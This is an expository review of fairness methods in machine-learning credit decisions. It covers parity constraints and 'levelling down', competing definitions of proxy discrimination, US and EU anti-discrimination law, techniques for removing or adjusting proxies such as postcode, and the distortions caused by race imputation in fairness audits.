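Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of effects by group in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks, each pairing one of four model types with one of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and ran each method on each task 20 times. The rate of favourable decisions for the worse-off group rose significantly in 64.1% of the 256 method-task combinations and fell in 3.1%. For the better-off group, it fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%.

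The table shows average rates of favourable decisions across the 32 tasks for four of the methods.

| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 48.9% → 44.6% | 34.8% → 38.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 48.9% → 46.2% | 34.8% → 35.4% |
| Equalised odds through changed decisions | 48.9% → 46.5% | 34.8% → 39.2% |
| FairSMOTE (rebalances the data and removes labels it identifies as biased) | 48.9% → 46.2% | 34.8% → 39.7% |

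Reweighting was unusually consistent. It significantly lowered the better-off group's rate in 22 tasks and raised the worse-off group's rate in 21, and it never moved either rate in the opposite direction.

The gains and losses don't cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. Under adversarial debiasing, the better-off group lost 2.6 points on average and the other group gained 0.6. Chen and colleagues also count every favourable decision as a benefit, even for people without the favourable true outcome. Among such people in the worse-off group, reweighting raised the rate of favourable decisions by 3.8 points. In lending, these would be borrowers who default, and each of them ends up $6,000 worse off in the earlier dollar example.

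By contrast, earlier studies of images and text found that parity methods often lowered performance for the better-off group without helping the other. One possible explanation is that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so a constraint measured on that data has little effect on new cases. Chen and colleagues' models had an average training error of 9%, and the constraints affected both groups in similar ways on training and test data. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it directly.

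### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses "levelling down" more broadly, to include any loss to the better-off group that serves only to narrow the gap, even if the same method also helps the worse-off group. A model that fits the zero-sum pattern can therefore also level down.

In one hypothetical example, a lung cancer screening system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first reclassify Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, accepting more false alarms to catch more cancers. They stop when further changes would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

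Parity methods can lower one group's approval rate instead of raising the other's because a parity rule allows any common rate, and developers pick the one that preserves the most accuracy. Changing uncertain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such decisions. In the table of ten applicants, refusing A's applicant with a 55% chance of repaying loses 0.1 expected correct decisions, while approving B's applicant with a 40% chance loses 0.2. The most accurate way to reach parity is therefore to refuse A's applicant rather than approve a second one from B.

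Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced the effect with example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each example raised the relevant rate for one gender and lowered it for the other. The IBM example used reweighting on German credit data. They also criticise the usual practice of reporting the size of the gap but not each group's rate, because readers can't see whether a group was made worse off.

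### When a stricter constraint helps nobody

Hu and Chen proved that tightening a parity constraint can make some people worse off and no one better off. They studied support vector machines, which separate approvals from refusals with a boundary, under the covariance constraint described above, and measured a group's welfare by the share of its members approved. Lowering ε tightens the constraint, which moves the boundary and raises the model's loss, but decisions change only when the boundary passes an applicant. Until then, a stricter constraint hurts the lender without changing any applicant's outcome.

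The same thing happens in the district example. Lowering ε from 0.009 to 0.0045 halves the covariance and changes the predicted risks from 18% to 16.5% in the north and from 12% to 13.5% in the south, which makes them less accurate. With a 15% cutoff, the lender still refuses everyone in the north and approves everyone in the south.

Tightening the constraint can take favourable decisions away from some people without giving them to anyone else. Suppose the lender's cutoff is 14% instead. Once ε falls below 0.003, the predicted risk in the south rises above 14% and the lender refuses everyone, including the 200 members of group 1 and 800 members of group 0 it approved under the looser constraint. The gap in approval rates is now zero, but both groups and the lender are worse off.

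So a decision-maker who always prefers the model with the smaller gap will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option when everyone prefers another. Hu and Chen also found cases of this on Adult, where each group's welfare rose and fell irregularly as they tightened the constraint. The theorem doesn't imply that stricter constraints usually do harm, and many of the combinations Chen and colleagues tested helped the worse-off group.

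### Replies on behalf of parity methods

An organisation can't always use separate cutoffs, because it may not know which group people belong to when it decides, or the law may forbid it to treat otherwise identical people differently. Goethals and colleagues accept that changing the data or the training may be better in such cases, even if it makes the ranking less accurate.

The charge of levelling down also depends on whether the benefit is scarce. If the lender can fund only six loans, refusing group A's applicant with a 55% chance frees a loan for someone in group B. In cancer screening, missing a white patient's cancer helps no one else unless follow-up appointments are limited.

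Where the benefit isn't scarce, developers can aim to raise the lower rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of equality between groups. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by applying MirrorFair, the strongest of their eight methods, only to the worse-off group. The better-off group received significantly more favourable decisions in 19 of 32 tasks than when the method was applied to everyone, and the worse-off group's rate was unchanged in 31. Accuracy was similar, and the overall rate of favourable decisions was about one percentage point higher. But the gap between groups was significantly larger in 16 tasks, and the approach again requires knowing everyone's group.

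A cruder version lowered the worse-off group's cutoff until the two groups' rates matched. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks, as one would expect from the comparison between three and four approvals per group.

Some defenders of parity would also reject welfare as the only test. Hu and Chen themselves accept that a sum of utilities leaves out some reasons to limit inequality, but they want people to state those reasons instead of relying on a metric.

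The strongest defence of parity methods applies when the labels are biased, because the accuracy these methods lose may not be real. Reweighting the lender's records produces the model that predicts 15% for everyone. The earlier comparison of losses showed that this model predicts worse than the one that uses district if the records are correct, but better if group 1's extra defaults are false.

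## When is it wrong to rely on a proxy?

A parity method narrows a gap between groups whichever features caused it. Under anti-discrimination law, the features themselves also matter, so a lender may refuse someone for missing payments but not for being Black. Postcode falls between these two cases. Scholars disagree about when using it amounts to discrimination by proxy, and the same model can be discriminatory under one definition and not under another.

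### Rival definitions

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact. A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it has that effect. The firm may want to exclude the group, but proxy discrimination can also be unintentional, when group membership predicts something the firm cares about and no other data capture that information more directly.

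Their example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. But it is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

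*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as a step in a model's calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The association has to run in both directions. A bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones uses a proxy for race if it lends only in the white ones. It doesn't if it lends in one of each because both are suburbs, since "suburban" reveals nothing about race here, even though the full zip code does. Datta and colleagues don't treat every use of a proxy as wrong. They leave human experts, whom they call a normative judgement oracle, to decide which uses are.

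A third kind of definition requires intention, so postcode is a proxy for race only if someone chose it to select people by race. The table applies all three definitions to the lender's two districts. The third row assumes both groups default at the same rate within each district.

| Role of district in the lender's model | Datta and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
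| All of its weight comes from revealing group (0.06) | Proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Part of its weight comes from the factory closure (0.05 of 0.11) | Proxy | Disputed | Not a proxy |
| All of its weight comes from the factory closure (0.05) | Proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| The lender chose it to keep group 1 out | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |

The second row matters most in practice because real postcodes usually carry several kinds of information. Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that zip code would not count as a proxy for race under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, since it also reflects wealth and income and would still predict repayment after controlling for race. That interpretation requires all of the feature's usefulness to come from race. But Prince and Schwarcz's definition includes the phrase "at least in part", which suggests a broader test that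 the second row would meet.

Tschantz explains these disagreements by splitting the definitions into parts. A feature has "capacity" if it can reveal the protected attribute, and a model "uses" the feature if the feature affects the model's output. Datta and colleagues require both. Prince and Schwarcz also require that the feature is used because of its capacity, while a causal definition by Kilbertus and colleagues requires the proxy to be causally downstream of the attribute.

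The reason a model uses a feature is hard to test. The with-and-without comparison described earlier can miss it because ridge regression, for example, might use postcode for its correlation with race even when race is available. A feature's capacity to act as a proxy also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If an employer in Atlanta buys hiring software marketed worldwide, it isn't obvious which of these correlations counts.

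Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns, and that no set of conditions is clearly necessary and sufficient for it. Banning every weak form of it would rule out almost all classification.

### Arguments about what makes a proxy wrong

One objection to proxies is that they can compound an earlier injustice. Suppose landlords once kept group 1 out of the south of the city. A lender that now refuses people for living in the north disadvantages group 1 a second time because of that exclusion. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, whose work Hellman discusses, defines a proxy as a feature that picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against the group. Under this definition, all four rows of the table would get the same verdict, which would depend on how the city became segregated.

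The objection is strongest when an organisation compounds its own wrong. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on its earlier admissions decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

But injustice has affected nearly everything that predicts repayment. Hellman points out that income would also be a proxy for race on the historical account, because discrimination in jobs and schooling affects what people earn. A lender that ignored income for this reason could harm borrowers. In the earlier dollar example, anyone with less than a 60% chance of repaying loses money on average by borrowing, whatever caused their situation. Past injustice is therefore better understood as one reason against using a feature, and other reasons can outweigh it. It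 also doesn't explain what is wrong in the insurance example, since people with a genetic risk would probably seek each other out even in a perfectly just society.

A different complaint is that lenders who use proxies judge people by their group. In the original district example, the lender refuses 200 reliable members of group 0 because many of their neighbours belong to a group that defaults more often. The usual reply is that all prediction works this way. An applicant with large debts gets a low score because other people with large debts defaulted. Anyone who makes this complaint has to explain why some generalisations are worse than others.

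Whether it is wrong to rely on a proxy might depend on whether people choose the attribute. Datta and colleagues note that American law doesn't treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate strongly with race. It might also depend on stigma. Tschantz discusses an argument by Alexander and Cole that the law forbids even accurate racial generalisations partly because the open use of race reinforces negative attitudes. Since a hidden proxy doesn't have this effect, Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn one while it stays hidden. But the people refused a loan still lose it, whether or not anyone discovers why.

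Greater accuracy doesn't by itself justify a lender's use of a proxy. Hellman argues that race and sex often improve predictions too, and the law restricts their use even when it is rational. Prince and Schwarcz list several reasons for restricting accurate predictors, including sharing risk across society and not deterring valuable behaviour. For example, people might avoid genetic tests or support groups if insurers could use them to set prices.

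The accuracy defence is much stronger for a feature that measures the relevant thing directly, such as the genetic test for sickle cell anaemia. It is weak for postcode in the original district example, where the gain in accuracy is tiny, and weaker still if the recorded defaults are wrong.

Other critics say that only outcomes matter. Prince and Schwarcz, quoted by Tschantz, argue that some laws exist to prevent particular outcomes for protected groups, so how those outcomes arise is secondary. The most segregated version of the lender's city supports their view, since deleting the group column there did very little for group 1.

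In a counterexample from Datta and colleagues, a bank favours white zip codes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Race no longer correlates with loan offers, so a check on offers finds nothing, although the bank still sorts people by race. Someone who cares only about outcomes could answer that the check should have counted the loans people took out. That seems right here, but it means that the reliability of an outcome test depends on which outcome it measures.

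### First-generation students

Hellman thinks the definitions conflict because "proxy" has two senses. In the descriptive sense, it refers to a statistical, historical or intentional connection between two traits. All three uses are common, and Hellman sees no way to decide which is correct. In the normative sense, calling postcode a proxy for race means people should treat a decision based on postcode as if it were based on race. The decision might still be permissible, but it would need a much stronger justification.

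Whether a feature is a proxy in this second sense depends on two disputed questions, one of which is what discrimination is. On the "reasons" view, an employer discriminates by race only by taking race as a reason for the decision. An employer who sincerely rejects race as a factor, but unconsciously rates a Black candidate lower, does not discriminate on this view. Machine learning would almost never discriminate by proxy either, because an algorithm has no reasons of its own. On the "causes" view, which Hellman prefers, an employer discriminates if race made a difference to how they treated the candidate.

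Hellman argues that the law protects some traits and not others because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than, say, sorting them by the first letter of their surname. On this view, a feature is a normative proxy only if using it expresses something similarly demeaning.

Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, a university can no longer count race in admissions. It might instead favour applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. On the reasons view, this is a strong candidate for proxy discrimination, since the university chose the criterion for its link with race. Hellman disagrees, because on the causes view the university's intention has no special importance, and favouring first-generation students is much less likely to demean anyone than favouring applicants by race.

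Hellman reaches the opposite conclusion about hiring software that marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. Nobody intended to exclude women, but rejecting Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Zip code in lending is a less clear case, but Hellman considers it a plausible proxy for race because Americans associate refusing loans by area with a history of racial exclusion.

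Social meaning is hard to apply as a standard in machine learning, however. Together, the 101 weak features described earlier can identify almost everyone's group, but nobody attaches social meaning to that combination. Hellman's test therefore seems to permit its use, even though it sorts people by group far more accurately than postcode does.

### American law

Intention is central in American constitutional law. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. As Hellman explains, the Court would have treated this as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely despite it.

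Disparate-impact claims don't require proof of intent to discriminate, but whether they are allowed depends on the statute. When the US Supreme Court accepted them for housing in 2015, it looked for wording about the consequences of actions, not just the state of mind behind them.

Federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026.

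The government has been stricter about intentional proxies. On 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memorandum with guidance for universities and other recipients of federal money. The memorandum, in a passage Hellman quotes, treats neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting as unlawful if they work as proxies and someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. The CFPB used almost the same wording in its 2026 credit rule.

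This approach can restrict a diversity programme more than an algorithm. The memorandum's wording appears to cover the university that chose first-generation status for its link with race, while the credit rule seems to allow a weight on postcode that nobody intended. The CFPB's commentary on that rule also states that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, but that problems could arise when staff also use discretion.

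The argument over the credit rule is mostly about the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB argued that these words don't refer to effects. Consumer advocates replied that the Supreme Court had used the same phrase about disparate impact in the 1971 case that allowed such claims in employment. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Supporters of the rule answered that Congress had written the ban two years before the report, and that only one federal appeals court had directly decided the question.

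The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The lawsuit filed in October 2026 was the second over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Lenders still face other laws. The Supreme Court's housing decision stands, so mortgage applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A lender that operates nationally may therefore have to check its model for disparate impact.

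### European law

European Union law also distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, but Hellman observes that the line between them is less sharp outside the United States. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services as well as employment, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination, which need not be intentional, means applying a neutral rule that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

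*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2015, resembles the postcode example. An electricity company had placed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents couldn't easily read them, but within reach elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise, it would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it, partly by showing that no less restrictive method would work. The Court also allowed a claim by a shopkeeper who was not Roma but suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. Members of group 0 who live in the north of the lender's city are in a similar position.

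The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict conditions. It doesn't list forbidden proxies, so whether a lender may use postcode still depends on discrimination law. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for credit and hiring systems, so whether they bind lenders yet depends on that amendment.

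Discrimination law may also fail to cover some unfair treatment. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most such laws apply only to protected characteristics. If software sorted people into new categories that didn't correlate with any protected characteristic, it could reinforce social inequality without breaking those laws.

### Choosing between equally accurate models

A firm may be able to reduce a proxy's effects without losing accuracy. Suppose 500 people from each group apply to the lender, which has two models that make equally many correct decisions. One relies on postcode and approves 350 people from group 0 and 200 from group 1. The other relies on rent payments and approves 320 and 230. Both approve 550 people in total, but the second narrows the gap in approval rates from 30 percentage points to 18.

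Lawyers call the second model a less discriminatory alternative. To find one, a lender can train many models with different features, settings and random starting points, discard those that are less accurate than its current model by more than a small tolerance, and choose the one with the smallest gap. It then needs to test that model on new applicants. With 500 people in each group, the measured gap has a margin of error of about six points, so the best result among hundreds of models may be partly due to luck.

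Under American employment law, a worker can win a disparate-impact case by showing that such an alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. But workers rarely have the data or software to look for one. In another passage that Tschantz quotes, Prince and Schwarcz predict that firms using AI will have little trouble defeating these claims. Grimmelmann and Westreich, whom Tschantz also discusses, would place more of the burden on employers by requiring them, once a worker has shown a disparate impact, to explain why their model predicts job performance and isn't merely using other features as a proxy for race.

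In comments on the credit rule, one industry group argued that lenders already have every incentive to drop policies that needlessly stop them making good loans. That is true when dropping a policy would raise profits, but if two models are equally profitable, the lender gains nothing by looking for the second and may never find it.

The stronger objection to a duty to search is that it makes the lender consider the effects on each group when choosing a model. Some supporters of the rule called this outcome balancing and said it risks being unfair to the other group. Opponents replied that credit isn't a competition for a fixed number of places, and that disparate-impact law doesn't require any particular outcome. In the example, though, the number of loans is fixed, and group 0 receives 30 fewer under the second model. Its members have lost something, but it is hard to argue that the lender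 owed them the first model, since that model was no better than the second at predicting who would repay.

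## What happens when proxies are removed or adjusted?

A lender that wants to stop relying on postcode can delete the column, alter its values, or limit its weight in the model. These remedies keep different amounts of the feature's information, and deletion keeps none.

### Deleting the feature

In the original district example, deleting district removes the 3.6-point gap between the groups' average predictions with little loss of accuracy, because district has no effect of its own.

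Deleting the district feature reduces accuracy more if the factory closure adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk in the north. A group-blind model that uses district then predicts 23% in the north and 12% in the south. Without district, it predicts 17.5% for everyone, including 800 people whose true risk is 25% and 800 whose true risk is 10%. Deletion removes both the 5-point difference due to the closure and the 6-point difference that stood in for group membership.

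Deleting proxies can also leave most of a gap in place. The 101 weak features described earlier reproduce 81% of the gap in default rates, and if a lender deleted 51 of them, the remaining 50 would still reproduce 68%. Partial deletion may still be worthwhile if the labels are biased, since Ceccon and colleagues found that flipped labels widened gaps less when proxies were weaker.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites research by Black and colleagues, who found that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. These lists can miss combinations of weak proxies.

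### Searching for combinations

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* describes a search for such combinations inside a trained model. A linear model adds up terms *wᵢxᵢ*, each a weight times a feature. A component of the model keeps some fraction of each term:

$$C = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

The component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. The auditor chooses a minimum for each, and a component that reaches both counts as a proxy. With 25 of the weak features, each term has an association of only 0.04, but their sum has one of 0.51.

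The algorithm fixes the minimum association and looks for the component with the most influence. This problem can be hard to solve exactly, so the paper also gives an approximate version that overestimates influence. The approximation never misses a proxy, but it can flag components that aren't proxies.

The researchers tested the search for proxies on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest single variable had an association of 0.73 with this attribute, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Setting aside any one variable made little difference because related variables still formed proxies nearly as strong.

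The result was different for an eight-input model that imitated a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The model had only weak proxies for race, and when the researchers exempted gang membership, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. A decision about one variable can therefore matter a great deal in a small model but hardly at all in one with many overlapping inputs.

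### Cancelling a proxy's causal influence

A deleted proxy can still influence predictions if it affects other features. Suppose living in the north raises people's debts by $2,000, perhaps because rents are higher there, and the lender's model adds 1 percentage point of risk for each $1,000 of debt. Even without the district column, living in the north raises a person's predicted risk by 2 percentage points.

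Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, deal with this using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their main example, the protected attribute *A* affects the proxy *P* and another feature *X*. The proxy also affects *X*, and the prediction *R* depends on both *P* and *X*:

$$X = aA + \gamma P + e, \qquad R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$$

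They then imagine an intervention that sets everyone's proxy to the same value *p*, whatever their group. This removes the arrow from *A* to *P*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$R = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \gamma)\,p + \lambda_X (aA + e)$$

The model is free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of *R* is the same for every *p*. That requires λ_P = −λ_X γ, so the prediction becomes λ_X(*X* − γ*P*). Training then chooses λ_X to minimise the average loss.

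So the lender keeps the district column and gives living in the north a weight of −2 points, which cancels the effect that living there has on the prediction through debt. Group membership can still affect the prediction in other ways. If members of group 1 owe $3,000 more for reasons unrelated to district, and the weight on debt stays the same, the gap between the groups' average predictions falls from 4.2 points to 3.

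Kilbertus and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that forbids every influence of the protected attribute except through features that people have accepted as legitimate. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate but applied to more competitive departments. If choice of department is accepted as legitimate, the rule allows gender to influence admission through that choice and forbids any other influence. But a model may need the protected attribute as an input to separate allowed from forbidden influences, because otherwise it can only drop the features that mix them.

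The main practical difficulty is estimating γ. A simple regression of debt on district gives $3,800 instead of $2,000, because 60% of the $3,000 group difference appears as a difference between districts. Controlling for group would correct the estimate here, but not if an unrecorded cause affected both district and debt. Kilbertus and colleagues report no experiments, and their method requires a correct causal graph, which generally can't be inferred from the data alone.

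### Erasing group information from the features

Other methods rewrite all the features so that they reveal less about group membership. One of the simplest is residualisation, which predicts each feature from the protected attribute and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values.

In group 1, 80% of people live in the north, so a member there has a residual of 0.2 and a member in the south has −0.8. In group 0, the residuals are 0.8 and −0.2. The residuals average zero in both groups, so a linear model gives both groups the same average prediction. With the factory closure, the model keeps the 5-point difference between north and south within each group. But it predicts 18.5% for a northern member of group 1 and 21.5% for a northern member of group 0, whose true risk is lower. Calculating the residuals also requires data on each person's group.

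Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, adapt residualisation to data without a recorded protected attribute. They fit a model that sorts people into hidden groups by patterns in their features, then residualise on the estimated probabilities of belonging to each group. They report that this can reduce disparities substantially with a modest loss of accuracy. However, the hidden groups may not correspond to race or sex. In regression problems, they choose among possible groupings by how well the final model predicts the outcome, but good prediction doesn't show that the grouping is the right one.

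Residualisation also leaves non-linear information behind. In the earlier example with two countries and two home languages, neither feature correlates with being an immigrant. Residualising therefore changes neither of them, and a decision tree can still identify every immigrant.

Learned representations are meant to remove more. Training turns the features into new numbers that should predict the outcome but not the group. One such method is *Learning fair representations*, from 2013, which appeared in the parity comparisons above. When *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* tested it on Adult, German credit and COMPAS, the method gave everyone in each dataset the same prediction. This closed the gap but was no more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Krco and colleagues obtained varied predictions from the same method, so the settings probably explain part of the failure.

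Even when a representation stays useful, someone may be able to recover the erased attribute. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on celebrity photographs, a classifier could still predict sex with 72% accuracy after the penalty on the features. A failed attempt at recovery is only weak evidence of erasure, since a more flexible model might succeed. The same caution applies to editing activations in language models.

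### Testing and correcting a single feature

Sharma's method changes only the features that fail a test. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, and finds the region with the largest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches the threshold

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here π is the group's share of the population. *B*, called a Bayes factor, is how many times as common the region must be among members as among non-members for the test to flag the feature. In the district example, the north is four times as common in group 1 as in group 0, so the test flags district at *B* = 3 but not at *B* = 19.

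Fixing *B* applies the same standard to small and large groups. If a lender instead flagged any region where at least 95% of people belonged to the group, a flagged region would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3%.

The test looks for the most revealing region because averages can hide it. In one of Sharma's simulations, group members were concentrated in a narrow band of the feature's values, so they made up 91% of the most revealing region even though the correlation between feature and group was only 0.02. In the Adult data, the test flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that reveal Asian or Pacific Islander race. A standard measure of average association ranked "United States" above all three.

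Once the test has flagged a feature, a second model learns a correction from the other features:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x_{\text{proxy}} + g(x_{\text{other}})$$

Training fits *g* to reduce the largest share of group members in any region, with a penalty on large corrections. Training uses the protected attribute, but applying the finished correction doesn't require it.

Sharma tried this on 2018 California census data, using a model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Among people without a high-school diploma, 29.4% belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with about 12% overall. This was just enough for the test to flag education at *B* = 3, a level Sharma chose for illustration. Accuracy in the table is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

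| Version of the education feature | Largest share of the group in any region | Accuracy gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 1.02 points |
| Strong random noise added | 14.9% | −0.04 points |
| Corrected by a neural network | 16.1% | 0.79 points |
| Corrected by decision trees | 15.4% | 0.77 points |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 points |

The corrections kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. But they depend only on features that the lender's model also receives, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature exactly. The inputs taken together therefore reveal as much about group membership as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers single features and not combinations. The main results show that a feature can pass the test, but they don't include the gap between groups' predictions,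 so they don't show whether applicants are treated more equally.

Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. According to the paper, the law is unsettled on whether lenders may use protected attributes this way during development.

### Training with the attribute, then masking it

Train-then-mask keeps the whole feature but limits it to its own effect. It has three steps:

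1. Train the model on all the features, including the protected attribute.
2. Set the protected attribute to the same value for everyone.
3. Add a constant to every prediction, chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible on separate data.

In the original district example, the first step gives group membership a weight of 0.10 and district a weight of 0. After masking, everyone gets the same prediction, which is 15% with the best constant. Deleting district gives the same result, but only because district has no effect of its own. In the factory closure example, the methods produce different models.

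| What the lender does | Weight on district | Gap in average predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses district and group | 0.05 | 13.0 points | 0.1398 |
| Deletes group | 0.11 | 6.6 points | 0.1414 |
| Trains with group, then masks it | 0.05 | 3.0 points | 0.1423 |
| Residualises district on group | 0.05 | 0 points | 0.1440 |
| Deletes district and group | 0 | 0 points | 0.1444 |

Masking leaves a 3-point gap because more members of group 1 live where the factory closed. Whether the lender should accept that gap is a moral question. Someone who thinks group 1 lives in the north because of past exclusion may object to the gap.

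*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* tested the method with linear models on three datasets. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap between groups in the share of people classified as positive.

| Dataset and attribute | All features | Attribute deleted | Train, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 82.5%, 17.0 points | 82.4%, 16.3 points | 82.3%, 9.2 points |
| German credit, age | 75%, 26 points | 73%, 23 points | 74%, 19 points |
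| COMPAS, race | 76.8%, 35 points | 76.5%, 22 points | 76.6%, 20 points |

Masking narrowed the gap more than deleting the attribute did, with almost the same accuracy. On the Adult dataset, however, most of the change came from classifying fewer men as high earners. The share of men classified as high earners fell from 24.3% to 18.8%, while the share of women rose from 8.0% to 9.6%.

Train-then-mask doesn't aim for equal admission rates, which can be an advantage. The paper gives an invented example of a college that discriminates against a group with much better test scores. The college admits three quarters of the group and half of everyone else, but rejects one member while admitting an identical applicant from outside the group. A parity method would add to the discrimination by reducing the group's lead in admission rate, while train-then-mask would increase that lead.

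The theory behind the method assumes that the protected attribute doesn't change how the other features rank people within a group. Linear and logistic models meet this condition, but neural networks may not. On the German credit dataset, a masked neural network ranked 26% of pairs of people within the same group in the opposite order from the network that used every feature.

Masking also removes label bias only if the bias affects a whole group equally, so that the group's weight absorbs it. If staff sent accounts to debt collectors early only for northern members of group 1, the weight on district would absorb part of the bias, and masking would leave that part in place. When the labels are correct, masking makes the predictions less accurate. In the factory example, the masked model underestimates risk by 5 points for everyone in group 1 and overestimates it by 5 points for everyone in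 group 0.

### When lenders have to guess people's race

Most of these methods require data on people's groups during training or testing. American lenders must record race for mortgages, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026) explains that federal rules have generally barred them from collecting it for other credit. Regulators and lenders therefore estimate it. In the best-known early case based on such estimates, regulators ordered Ally Bank in 2013 to pay $80 million over car loans.

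The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a surname *s* and an area *g* to estimate the probability of each race *r*:

$$P(r \mid s, g) \;\propto\; P(r \mid s)\, P(g \mid r)$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If an area contains 4 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of its white residents, someone there with that surname has an 80% chance of being Black. This calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't true when relatives live near one another.

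Wrong guesses about group membership mix the groups. If 20% of the people labelled as each group in the original district example belonged to the other, the default rates for the labelled groups would be 18% and 12%. An auditor would see a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

The 2026 paper tested this on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of those who described themselves as Black, the software labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters.

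| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Imputed race | Self-reported, with controls | Imputed, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |
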